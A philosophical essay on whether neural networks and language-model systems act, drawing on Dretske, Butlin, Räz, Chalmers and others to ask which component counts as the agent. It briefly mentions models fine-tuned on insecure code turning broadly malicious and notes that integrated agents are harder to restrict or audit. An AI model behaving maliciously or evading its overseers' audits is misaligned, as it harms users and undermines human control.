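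The game player needs the `argmax` line and the line that sends the move, as the bird needs a beak, but these lines don't make the move an action. If anything makes it one, it is the training, which raised the value of "right" in situations where moving right led to reward. On Dretske's theory, whether an output is an action doesn't depend on what executes it, so anyone who accepts the theory should reject the premise that whatever doesn't execute its own outputs doesn't act.

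Hand-written code can still prevent an output from being an action. If a programmer replaces `argmax` with `argmin`, the game player stays where it is because "stay" has the lowest value, though no reward favoured staying there. The network's state still causes the output, but no longer in the way that learning established.

Dretske would not have welcomed this application of his theory. As Butlin notes with some surprise, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Engineers build the network but don't set its weights by hand, so it is hard to see why it can't be both artificial and a product of learning.

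Ludwig raises two objections that would apply to both birds and networks. The first is that one belief can lead to many kinds of behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske's model, in which learning ties a state to a type of movement, fits the bird much better than a person.

Ludwig also objects that the content of the state explains nothing. The state gets the job of indicating red pellets only when it starts to control pecking, so having that job can't be why it controls pecking. The explanation is instead that the state used to occur when red pellets were around. This is a serious problem for Dretske's claim that beliefs explain behaviour through their content. It is less of a problem for the narrower idea that a history of learning separates actions from other outputs, which is the idea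 that matters for networks.

### Evolution and design as rivals to learning

If a state can come to control behaviour because of what it correlates with, learning isn't the only process that could bring this about. According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) asked in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* why evolution or design should not do equally well.

The quickest reply is that too many things would be agents if design or evolution were enough. An engineer gives a thermostat an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, evolved an internal state that correlates with the season and changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply simple but unsatisfying. It won't persuade anyone who, like Chai and Railton, is willing to place a light switch at the bottom of a scale of agency.

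Butlin suggests that autonomy, in Russell and Norvig's sense of independence from what the designers knew, might provide more of a justification. A thermostat responds to cold only because its designer already knew what to do about cold.

Another reply is that learning settles what a state represents. Richardson describes bacteria with a magnetic sensor that steers them towards magnetic north, and so down and away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. The sensor might indicate north or it might indicate safe water, and the bacteria's evolution fits both descriptions. If someone holds a magnet nearby and lures a bacterium up to its death, it is unclear whether the sensor's signal was wrong. But when an animal can learn new signs of the same danger, Dretske takes its internal state to represent the danger, because the signs change over time while the danger stays the same.

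In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that agency requires learning. An agent must control what it does, which means that the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and Räz argues that a system can come to own a mechanism only by learning. The test case is projective simulation, a reinforcement-learning model in which an input activates one node of a network and the activity then moves probabilistically from node to node until it reaches an output.

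In one game, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the model has to block it by moving the same way. Every link starts with a weight of 1, so the model moves at random. Each success adds 1 to the link it has just used. After nine successes with the right-pointing arrow, the two links from that arrow have weights of 10 and 1, and the model makes the correct move with a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. (This leaves out an optional setting that makes the model slowly forget.)

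Räz doesn't count the model's first moves as actions, because everything about them comes from the designers or a random-number generator. The model's later probabilities for each move come from its interactions with the attacker, and Räz calls them simple reasons of the model's own. A model with the correct moves wired in is not a candidate for agency, however well it plays. If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds, the wired model gets every move wrong from then on. In simulations of this reversal, one learning model's success rate fell from over 90% to under 10% and then recovered.

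Räz also considers another wired model, which repeats a move that succeeded and switches after a failure. It copes with the reversal, and its moves depend on its past. Räz still denies that it acts, because its designers fixed its response to every possible history. But the designers of projective simulation wrote a learning rule that, together with the random draws, also fixes a response to every history. The difference seems to be one of degree, in how much the designers had to know about the task.

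The difference is much larger in a maze with 46 open positions, where the model gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. In simulations, the model wasn't given a route, but its average number of steps to the goal fell from several hundred to about 15 (the shortest route takes 14). A wired model that stored the best route for every possible arrangement of walls would need an impractical amount of memory even for a fairly small maze.

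These points about ownership and autonomy are good reasons to deny that a designed mechanism produces a system's own actions, but weak reasons to deny it of an evolved one. A thermostat's designer has a competing claim to its mechanism. A spider that inherits its way of walking has no designer, so it is hard to say who else the mechanism could belong to. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement without claiming to have fully justified it. Whether it is justified matters little for neural networks, since training sets their weights.

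### AlexNet

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. The image classifier AlexNet meets all three. After some training, a pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the network learns to give "panda" a high probability when the pattern occurs. The network in the cat flap learns in the same way. But AlexNet pursues no goal, and Butlin thinks it unnatural to call it an agent.

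A follower of Dretske could reply that labelling a picture is a very small action. The way we naturally describe AlexNet can't settle this. Butlin's argument is stronger when it identifies what AlexNet lacks, which is clear from a comparison with DQN, a network that plays Atari games.

AlexNet learned from the correct label for each picture, and its answer to one picture didn't affect which picture came next. DQN's only feedback was the change in the game's score, which doesn't show what the best move would have been. Its moves also changed what appeared on the screen. To do well over a whole game, it had to learn to reach situations where it could score later, even if getting there earned no points.

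Butlin calls behaviour instrumental if a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode of interaction. On Butlin's instrumental view, an agent is a system that fits at least some of its outputs to particular inputs through a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process is sensitive to instrumental value if information about how outputs lead from one input to the next influences it, and if its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over an episode.

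Butlin does not count a robot programmed to take the shortest way through one particular maze as an agent, because it has learned nothing, even though it behaves instrumentally. AlexNet has learned, but Butlin does not count it as an agent either, because it does not behave instrumentally.

### How credit reaches an earlier move

DQN learns through a method called Q-learning. $Q(s,a)$ stands for the total reward the system expects if it makes move $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual. After each move, the method compares this estimate with what happened, using the temporal difference error:

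$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the move that looks best there, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. If the error is positive, the move turned out better than expected and its estimated value goes up.

Suppose the game player starts in a room with a coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the round. Going right earns nothing but leads to a second room, where opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the round. The system's estimate for taking the coin is already 1, and its other estimates are 0. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let each update move an estimate halfway towards its target. During training the program sometimes tries a random move, so it eventually goes right.

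On that first visit, going right produces no error, since it earns nothing and the second room still looks worthless. Then the system opens the chest. The round is over, so there is no next move to add, and the error is

$$10 + 0 - 0 = 10$$

The estimate for opening the chest rises halfway, from 0 to 5. The estimate for going right is still 0. The next time the system happens to go right, it again earns nothing, but now it arrives in a room that looks valuable:

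$$0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$$

The estimate for going right rises to 2.25, more than the 1 point for the coin. From now on `argmax` picks "right" in the first room, although that move has never earned a point and nobody labelled it correct. With more rounds, the two estimates approach 10 and 9.

If the programmer had set $\gamma$ to 0, the second error would have been 0 and the system would have kept taking the coin. So hand-written code matters more on Butlin's view than on Dretske's. Programmers wrote the update rule and chose $\gamma$. During training, some code also had to carry out each move so that the next input would depend on it. Without that loop, the network could not have learned to value going right in this way. Execution is therefore part of the history that makes an output an action, whichever component does the executing.

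Butlin also accepts Monte Carlo control, so passing credit back one step at a time isn't essential. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many complete rounds, averages the total reward that followed each move and then favours the moves with higher averages. The system never represents which state a move leads to, but the averages still depend on where the moves lead.

Butlin doesn't count systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best as agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. By that standard, Räz's arrow game doesn't produce an agent either, because the model's moves don't affect which arrow comes next and each move is rewarded immediately or not at all. The maze does meet the standard, since most steps bring no reward and only lead to a better position. The two examples have only learning in common, so Räz and Butlin disagree about whether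 learning to respond well is enough or whether the system must also learn to exploit the effects of its own responses.

### Functions and goals

Butlin uses the same difference to explain how a system can have a goal. Biologists say that the heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that did so. Training likewise preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects, and Butlin argues that features of the network therefore have functions too. But something can persist because of its effects without having a function. In a standard counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to fix it, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. There is a stronger case that learning from feedback produces functions, because it can build up complex abilities and because evolution or engineers gave systems the capacity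 to learn.

AlexNet's features therefore have functions, as a heart does, but only a system like DQN has a goal, because we can explain its individual moves by what they tend to contribute to reward over a whole game. When the game player takes the coin and misses the chest, it does worse at achieving that goal, even if every part is working properly.

The bird didn't decide what tastes good. Evolution made some things palatable to it before it had pecked at anything, yet few people would conclude that evolution, rather than the bird, eats the pellets. Similarly, the goal may belong to the network even though engineers decided what to reward.

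### Looking ahead

After training, the game player's estimate of 2.25 for going right contains no information about a chest. Other systems learn a model of their environment that predicts the state and reward each move will bring, and they use it to search through possible moves before choosing one. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

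The two kinds of system behave differently if someone empties the chest. One that has learned a model records that the chest now brings 0, so on its next round it calculates that going right leads to nothing and takes the coin. The system with only stored estimates lowers its value for opening the chest but still rates going right above the coin, so it returns to the second room at least once more. The behaviour of the system with a model depends on where each move leads, much as a person's would if the chest were their reason for going.

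In R-Max, a model-based method that Butlin described in 2022, the learned model is a pair of tables, and hand-written code does the searching. Under Dretske's conditions, the code plays no part in making behaviour count as action. But if searching turns action into action for reasons, the code plays a large part in that change. A network that did the searching internally would avoid this difficulty, but whether any network does this is an empirical question.

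*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) draws on computational neuroscience and goes further. It takes the essential property of agency to be the ability to form counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if the agent took one action or another. The definition deliberately covers both natural and artificial agents.

A system can model outcomes without learning from reward, and vice versa. A chess program whose programmers supplied all the rules can work out what would follow from each move. It has the property that Davoody Beni's criterion treats as essential, but Butlin says that planning with a supplied model isn't enough for agency, because it involves no learning. The trained game player has learned from reward, but its number for each move only summarises how well things tend to go afterwards, which isn't enough if an agent must model the outcomes themselves.

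### A network that has stopped learning

Engineers often train a system by reward and then freeze its weights. If an agent is anything that can learn from the effects of its outputs, the system was already an agent before training, when it moved at random, and stopped being one when its weights were frozen. Butlin prefers to start from actions, which are outputs with the right kind of causal history. On this approach, the system gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after its weights are frozen. This seems the better answer, because a person who couldn't form new memories would still be acting when they made a cup of tea.

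Räz's paper supports both answers. A frozen network acquired its control by learning, but Räz also says that the mechanism behind an action should be able to change through interaction with the environment.

Ludwig asks us to imagine learning that someone has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain what they did by their reasons, but Dretske's theory doesn't allow this because it relies on history. Butlin accepts this consequence in a related case, saying that a perfect replica of a human being that formed by chance in a swamp would not at first be an agent.

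A similar case involves two networks. The first is trained by reward to play a game, and the second is trained by supervised learning to give the first one's move in every state. The two could play identically and, in principle, have identical weights. Butlin holds that only the first acts. If the second network moves right, for example, the value of going right explains that move only because it explains where the training data came from. The second network's own training was insensitive to that value.

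If this is correct, nobody could tell whether a network is an agent by watching it or examining its weights; they would need the training records. Butlin argues in defence that an account based on what happens just before an output can't separate DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning at that point. But this only helps if we are already sure that the two should be separated. The verdict on the copied player is probably the hardest part of Butlin's view to accept.

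### A model that only predicts text

A language model trained only to predict text meets Dretske's original conditions in the same way as AlexNet. Its internal states correlate with features of the text so far, and it learns to favour certain next words because of those correlations. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) similarly concludes that language models are already agents if pursuing an objective is enough for agency, since their training minimises a measure of error. The paper treats this as a sign that such criteria are less precise than they look.

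Butlin denies that language models trained to predict the next word are agents. During training, the model predicts a word and is then given the word that actually came next as feedback. Its prediction doesn't change what it reads afterwards, so it can't learn to choose words for their later effects. When people use the model, a program adds each new word to the input. Choosing words this way would then be useful, but training never rewarded the model for it.

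Looking several words ahead would not be enough for agency. Some translation programs use beam search, which compares the probabilities of several possible sentences before committing to one. Butlin doesn't count this as agency, because the output is the whole sentence and the program doesn't select it for its effect on later inputs. Even a network that had learned to do something similar internally would not qualify if it did so only to predict the next word better.

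People choose words for their effects, and a model that learns from what they wrote will reproduce many of those choices. By Butlin's reasoning, such a model is in the same position as the network that copies a game player. But its skill at prediction could be a step towards agency. Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluates the resulting states of the conversation and chooses its reply accordingly. Such a system would be capable of instrumental action and would have something like the counterfactual models that Davoody Beni requires.

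### A model rewarded for using tools

Suppose engineers train the text-predicting model further on questions that it can answer only by using tools. The model calls `search`, the harness adds the results to its input, and the model calls `read_file` on one of them and writes an answer. It receives a reward if the answer is correct. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable, including the initial search, which received no reward of its own.

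This appears to meet Butlin's conditions. The model's outputs change its later inputs, the reward depends on the whole episode, and training reinforces early calls because of what they lead to. The method resembles Monte Carlo control more than Q-learning, but Butlin accepts both. Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* likewise describes reinforcement learning as the basis for agency in artificial systems, and treats moral responsibility as a further question.

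The case is less clear when people reward a model for single replies, as the developers of InstructGPT did with GPT-3. If the output is the whole reply, the model resembles the player of slot machines, who makes one choice and receives one payment. If each token is an output, the reply resembles an episode, because every token changes the input for the next one and the reward arrives at the end. This ambiguity matters less when the model uses tools, because a file or a search engine supplies part of what the model reads next, and the model has to learn to deal with it.

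On Butlin's view, the way engineers teach a model to use tools therefore greatly affects whether its tool calls count as actions. If they train it to reproduce recorded examples of good tool calls, it learns by imitation, and the same conclusion follows as for the copied game player. Many models have probably learned from both imitation and reward. For these models, Butlin's idea that agency comes gradually suggests comparing their behavior before and after the reward training. If a model called `search` first in 10% of attempts before that training and in 90% afterwards, the reward explains most of those calls. If the figure was 90% all along, imitation explains them, and the case for calling them actions is much weaker.

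Rewarding a model on many different tasks may also give it goals that conflict. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary from April 2026, Shea argues that accounts based on internal representations of goals should also require some coherence among those goals. Someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or they will keep undoing what they have just achieved. The game player avoids this problem because it has only one score to increase. A language model that learned to be thorough on some tasks and to save money on others might pay for an expensive search, then refuse to pay for the cheap download that would make the search useful. Each of these calls could have the history that Butlin requires, but Shea would count the system as less of an agent because its calls work against one another.

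## Whether the agent is the network, the program or the whole system

A user asks the tool-using model to tidy a folder, and it deletes `notes.txt`. "It" could refer to at least five things: the weights, which are stored unchanged in many data centres at once; the copy of the network that was running for this user; that copy together with the loops that kept calling it; the full system with its memory files and tools; or the system and the user together. The objection that a network only produces numbers while fixed code does the rest is aimed at the smaller candidates and may not count against the larger ones.

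### An argument that would also cover people

The objection assumed that only something that executes outputs can act. Someone might defend a stronger claim, that anything relying on a fixed mechanism to carry out its outputs cannot act. This claim would also exclude the full system, because its parser and tool code stay the same whatever the network returns.

It would also exclude people. When a woman raises her arm, her brain sends signals to circuits in her spinal cord, which drive her muscles, and she designed none of this. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that compares language-model agents with brains, describes fast loops in the spinal cord and brainstem that correct errors and stabilise posture, breathing and walking. Slower brain systems influence the body through these loops. Even the choice between competing movements depends partly on circuits that connect the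 cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The argument would run:

1. Nothing that relies on a fixed mechanism to carry out its outputs can act.
2. People rely on such mechanisms in their spinal cords and muscles.
3. So people cannot act.

People do act, so one of the premises is false. A defender could dispute the second, since muscles grow stronger with use and spinal circuits adapt, while a parser stays the same until a programmer edits it. But it is hard to see why this difference should matter. Some paralysed people use a brain implant to move a cursor, with software translating the implant's signals into movements. Someone who spells out a message this way is writing it, and would still be writing it if the engineers stopped adjusting the software.

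A better reply is that a woman's nerves and muscles are parts of her, so she isn't relying on anything else to move her arm. This reply drops the claim about fixed mechanisms and depends entirely on what counts as part of the agent.

### The brain and the person

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that we should say a person raises her arm, not that her brain does. They coined the term "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the theory of parts and wholes) for the mistake of ascribing to a part of a creature something that makes sense only for the whole creature. They thought neuroscientists made this mistake when they wrote that the brain believes, decides or interprets. They argued that we apply such words to creatures that look around, hesitate, reach for things and answer questions, and a brain does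 none of these.

By the same reasoning, "the network deleted the file" is like "her motor cortex waved". The objection is then right that the network does not act, but this is because the network is only a part of the system, not because another part executes its outputs. A person can wave even though her motor cortex can't, so the whole system might still act even if the network doesn't. Whether it does is a further question, since many wholes, such as cars, are not agents.

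Bennett and Hacker would probably not accept the full system as an agent either. They follow Wittgenstein in applying psychological words only to human beings and to things that behave like them, and a program that renames and deletes files behaves little like a human being. Dennett, who debated them, thought it reasonable to attribute simpler versions of belief and decision to parts of a person. If he was right, it makes sense to ask whether the network has such states on its own, but even if it does, that wouldn't mean the network deleted the file.

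The comparison with a brain is limited because the same weights can run in thousands of harnesses at once, and each harness makes them part of a different system. A brain normally spends its life in one body, so it is clear which whole it belongs to.

### Weights, copies and conversations

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity connected with a language model would have the mental states, if there are any. The entities they consider are also candidates for the agent, because if something deleted the file for a reason, that same thing should have had the reason.

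The weights explain why the same skills and habits turn up in different conversations. But Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers gives three reasons to look beyond the weights. First, a model, in the sense of a function with particular weights, is an abstract object that might never run. Second, it does not change during a conversation. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits all its behaviour. The first reason seems enough to rule out the model as the agent, because an abstract function cannot itself delete a file.

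A running copy does exist at a particular time and place, but hardware is a poor way to pick one out. A provider may send successive inputs from one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can work on several conversations at once. If each piece of hardware were an agent, several agents would have taken turns tidying the folder, each while also working on other users' conversations.

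Of these existing proposals, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever the hardware. This view explains why something the user wrote an hour ago can affect a tool call now. It works less well when a service switches models partway through a conversation, since each model would then be a separate agent. Chalmers avoids this problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by identifying the thing we talk to, which he calls a quasi-agent, with a thread of conversation and memory that can continue across several models.

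Jonathan Birch doubts that anything with a mind persists through a conversation. According to Keeling and Street (2026), he reasons that several models may contribute to a single character in one conversation, so the character can't be one continuous thing with a mind. In Birch's view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, and the lasting conversational partner is an illusion.

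Beckmann and Butlin answer that the connections are much richer. Whenever the network processes a token, each attention head (one of the units that carry out self-attention) stores two lists of numbers. One list, the key, indicates what kind of information is available, and the other, the value, holds the information itself. At a later token, the network compares a new list, the query, with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. In the model Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on

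$$8 \text{ heads} \times 80 \text{ layers} \times 100 \text{ earlier tokens} = 64{,}000$$

such links, and each link carries 128 numbers.

The figure is impressive but may not settle the dispute, because a provider can delete the stored keys and values and recompute them from the transcript and the weights. The transcript and the weights therefore already determine everything the links contain. Beckmann and Butlin could reply that a woman's memories would still connect her with her past even if a scientist could reconstruct them from a perfect record of her life.

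They also propose that the right unit might involve a persona, a stable character that the network's internal activity supports. For example, when engineers train a model further on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, it can start to behave like a broadly malicious character in unrelated conversations. If personas are the right unit, a prompt that turns a helpful assistant into a different character halfway through a job may replace one agent with another.

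*Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) treats this kind of instability as a reason to doubt that language-model agents are agents, and recommends measuring their identity and consistency before, during and after deployment. Instability does make it doubtful that a system has its own months-long projects, but minimal agency requires less stability. For example, a spider that forgot everything once a minute could still act by walking across a table.

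A single run of the network is a particularly weak candidate for agency because it yields only one token's probabilities, although Birch considers single runs among the few plausible candidates for consciousness. The network together with its loops is the smallest candidate that can finish a tool call and try something else if the call fails. To keep anything after the conversation ends, such as a plan for next week, the system also needs a memory, which is often a text file outside the network.

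### The room and the notebook

It may seem odd that a text file or a simple program loop could be part of an agent. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since 1980, when John Searle described the Chinese Room. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* recounts the thought experiment, in which an English speaker produces correct Chinese sentences by following instructions written in English. The person doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not understanding.

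The systems reply is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the instructions and the slips of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the instructions and do all the work mentally. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders respond that one head would then contain two systems. If someone told the person a story in Chinese and asked about it in Chinese, they would get a good answer, but if they asked in English, the person would be unable to answer.

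The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument shows that a whole can have a property that one of its parts lacks. So even if a network does not act, it doesn't follow that the system containing it does not act. But the reply gives no positive reason to think that the room understands anything. The person in the room mechanically follows rules that someone else wrote, so the closest counterpart in the tool-using model is the hardware or the control code, not the network. Nobody disputes that the parser does not understand what a file is. Searle separately claims that a machine's symbols have only the meaning people give them. If that is true, it applies to the whole system as well.

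Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that parts of a mind can lie outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without checking. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, because the note plays the same role as an ordinary memory. By this standard, the software behind a brain implant might be part of the implant's user, and a memory file might be part of an artificial agent.

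But Otto would still be an agent if he lost his notebook. The extended mind thesis allows an existing agent to grow, but it doesn't explain how parts that are not agents could form one. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that language-model agents give this debate an "unusual twist", because the parts outside the network include memory, action selection and the connections for sensing and acting, which many people would consider the core of a mind. Anyone who thinks the assembled system acts for reasons therefore needs an argument that it has any beliefs or desires.

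### Beliefs in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make such an argument in *AI Wellbeing* about language agents, which they define as language models inside a larger program that lets them observe, remember and plan. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that includes an occupation, relationships and goals. The program records the inhabitant's observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. It uses the language model to rate how important each memory is, draw general conclusions from the memories and write a plan for the day, then adds the conclusions and plans to the file.

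One inhabitant's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the inhabitant believes or desires something if its memory stream contains a sentence saying so.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then check this proposal against the main theories of belief and desire. Some philosophers think that to desire a party is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring the party about if one's beliefs were true, and the inhabitant had that disposition. The inhabitant also meets Dennett's condition, that attributing beliefs and desires makes sense of its behaviour, since little besides the goal of a party would connect the day's many conversations. Jerry Fodor's theory requires internal states that have content, cause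 behaviour and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the file meet these requirements, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that "their language of thought is English!"

Not every theory of belief implies that language agents have beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that full belief involves dispositions to conscious experience, so a language agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Theories that define belief by the details of human psychology may exclude language agents too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard these as minority views.

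If their argument works, the beliefs belong to the full system. Suppose a programmer deletes the lines that retrieve memories and add them to the prompt. The sentence about the party stays in the file, but it no longer affects anything, so it is no longer a belief. So the control code both carries out the network's outputs and helps make a stored sentence a belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model to a cerebral cortex and doubt that a model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

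A marionette could also behave as if it had beliefs and desires, but no one would say it has any. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because the explanation of everything it does includes the puppeteer's thoughts about what it will do. They use the same condition to exclude companies and characters in novels. When Microsoft sues Google, for example, a lawyer files the papers because of what the lawyer believes about Microsoft's actions. Smallville's designers had no thoughts about the party planner's particular invitations, so the condition does not exclude the party planner.

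A tool-using model that follows orders is a less obvious case. If the user typed "delete `notes.txt`", the explanation of the deletion includes the user's desire for it. But the condition excludes only systems whose every behaviour has such an explanation. An employee who follows an instruction is not a marionette either. A user who asks for a tidy folder has no thoughts about most of the tool calls that follow, so a desire for those particular calls can't explain them.

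Patrick Butlin replied to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2024). Its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, raises the worry that language agents may not be agents, because they select their outputs by querying language models. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, the requirement in Butlin's answer is again sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it changes itself in response to information about its goals and so becomes more likely, over many steps, to produce outputs that serve them.

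Butlin applies this criterion to four kinds of system:

- A chatbot that has only learned to predict text is a borderline case, depending on how systematically it learns from the conversation in its prompt.
- A chatbot trained on human feedback qualifies, although its training rewarded single replies and not whole conversations.
- The inhabitants of Smallville qualify, because memory, reflection and explicit goals let them learn which outputs serve those goals.
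- Reflexion, a system designed to evaluate its own attempts and use the results in later ones, qualifies most clearly.

While Smallville runs, the text that the program stores and retrieves changes, but the network's weights do not. So the system can meet the criterion through learning that takes place outside the network. Butlin's earlier argument (2022) about DQN concerned learning that changes the weights. If the verdicts on both systems are right, a network that only predicts text can be part of an agent without being one.

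Butlin therefore agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that these systems act, but doubts that they desire anything. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds switched off but sees nothing good in doing so. The state that drives him combines with his beliefs to cause behaviour, as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on a radio. A written goal that leads a program to organise a party might be the same kind of state.

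According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin sets two further conditions for desire. First, the process that selects actions must succeed or fail according to whether those actions serve the system's objectives. A language model's original function is to predict text, and it is an empirical question whether training has also given it the function of working out how to achieve a stated goal. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent, for example through a common reward signal, or through frustration that leads it to drop a desire. Smallville's inhabitants do not meet this second condition because the designers fixed their goals, and reflection changes only their memories.

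The coherence condition may describe mature human desires better than desire in general. Most people would say that a newborn baby wants milk, although it didn't acquire its hunger by any such process. Butlin argued in 2017, however, that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. A programmer could partly meet the condition by adding a routine that reviews the list of goals each night and removes those that keep failing. That change would affect only the harness, so the harness could help to determine whether the system has desires as well as whether it has beliefs.

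### The Cartesian cut

Even if the code and the memory file can belong to an agent, they might be too loosely connected to the network to form an agent with it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* uses "Cartesian cut" to mean the boundary between an agent's learned core and its engineered runtime, which is roughly the harness. The name alludes to Descartes's division between mind and body, but the paper applies it to software and makes no metaphysical claim. Everything that crosses the boundary must be in text or some other fixed format. For example, if the harness gives up after five failed tool calls, the network's outputs can reflect this limit only if the prompt includes it.

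The paper calls control exogenous when functions such as setting goals, granting permissions, storing memories, stopping and recovering from errors lie outside the learned model, and endogenous when the learned system performs them itself. The network's training doesn't determine where the cut lies. A network trained by reward to use tools can still run inside a harness that controls when it stops and what it remembers. So a tool call can have the learning history that Butlin requires of an action even in a system with a very strong cut.

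Brains have no comparable division between network and program. As they evolved, newer circuits usually adjusted and coordinated older ones rather than replacing them. Each layer has its own internal state and can learn in its own way. The circuits that make decisions have continuous access to signals about arousal, the state of the body and errors in movement, whereas a language-model agent has to turn such information into tokens before the network can use it. Brains also evolved first to control behaviour, with prediction later improving that control, while language models first learn to predict text and engineers then add a way to act.

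This weakens the comparison between a parser and a muscle. An agent can act on the world through a narrow channel, as people do when they play chess by post or write with a brain implant. But in a language-model agent, the narrow channel is inside the supposed agent. That makes the full system less like a person with a slow connection and more like an office whose staff communicate only by memo. Some philosophers think such groups can act, but that is more controversial than saying the implant user can.

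The paper describes three designs, which it treats as regions of a continuous range:

| Design | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people, institutions and strict code | Useful plans, checks and forecasts from a system that doesn't act on its own | People may rely too much on bad advice |
| Cartesian agents | Divided between a learned core and a harness | Quick to build from existing models and tools, and easy to monitor | Small changes to the harness can change behaviour, and errors add up over long tasks |
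| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | Better adjustment to the effects of its own actions | Harder to restrict or audit |

Scientist AI, a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to explain the world and estimate uncertainty, is a bounded service. MuZero and Dreamer, which learn models of their environment to choose better moves, are steps towards integrated agents. Cartesian agents are the most common kind today, although training networks on tool use with rewards is already moving some control functions into them.

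The best candidate for the agent probably differs between these designs. With a bounded service, the system advises and a person decides what to do, so the person is the one who acts. In a Cartesian agent, the network needs the harness to remember, stop and recover. In a fully integrated agent, the learned component would contain most of what makes the system an agent, and the remaining code would come closer to just carrying out its outputs.

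### Taking an agent apart

*Decomposing Agency*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author, takes the separation of functions further by dividing agency into goals, the ability to carry things out, awareness of the situation and the ability to plan. Someone who wants a cup of tea normally has all four, since they want the tea, have hands and legs, know where the kettle is and can work out what to do. But the four can come from different sources. A patient in a coma may supply only the goals, as wishes that a doctor tries to respect, while the doctor supplies the rest. A company can have the goal of making money for its shareholders while its board does the planning.

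When the tool-using model tidies the folder, the user's request supplies the goal, the network does most of the planning, the tool results provide awareness of the situation and the harness carries out the actions. The premise that only the part that carries out the actions can act therefore looks arbitrary, because it singles out one of four features. One could equally say that only something that plans can act, which would make the network the agent rather than the harness.

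Dividing the features among separate parts does not tell us when those parts form a new agent. A driver with a destination, a navigation app and a car also have all four features between them, but we would naturally say that the driver acts and uses the app and the car. The folder case is different because the user can leave and the system will keep choosing and correcting its steps, whereas the app and the car cannot make the trip without the driver.

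A reader of the essay objected that the features depend on one another. What an agent needs to know depends on what it wants, and it often has to act to find out more. The reader expected parts that developed together to work better than parts from different sources, and cited bureaucracies as evidence. But that objection concerns performance, and a system can be an agent even if it performs poorly.

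### The system together with its users

When the user stays, it can be hard to say whose action the deletion was. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that people and language models together can produce what they call "midtended" agency. An ordinary tool helps a person carry out an intention they already have, but a language model can also influence the intention while it is forming. Suppose the user had no opinion about `notes.txt` until the system suggested deleting it, and then clicked "yes". The user authorised the deletion, but the idea came from the system, so a candidate agent that includes both explains the deletion better than either does alone. This explanation doesn't apply to a system that works through the night while its user is asleep.

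Timaite and Castelle reject the search for the right component. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency arises from social interactions in which people treat something as an agent and hold it to account, and that it is not a property an individual thing has in any amount. On this view, agency can vary with the observer and the legal setting.

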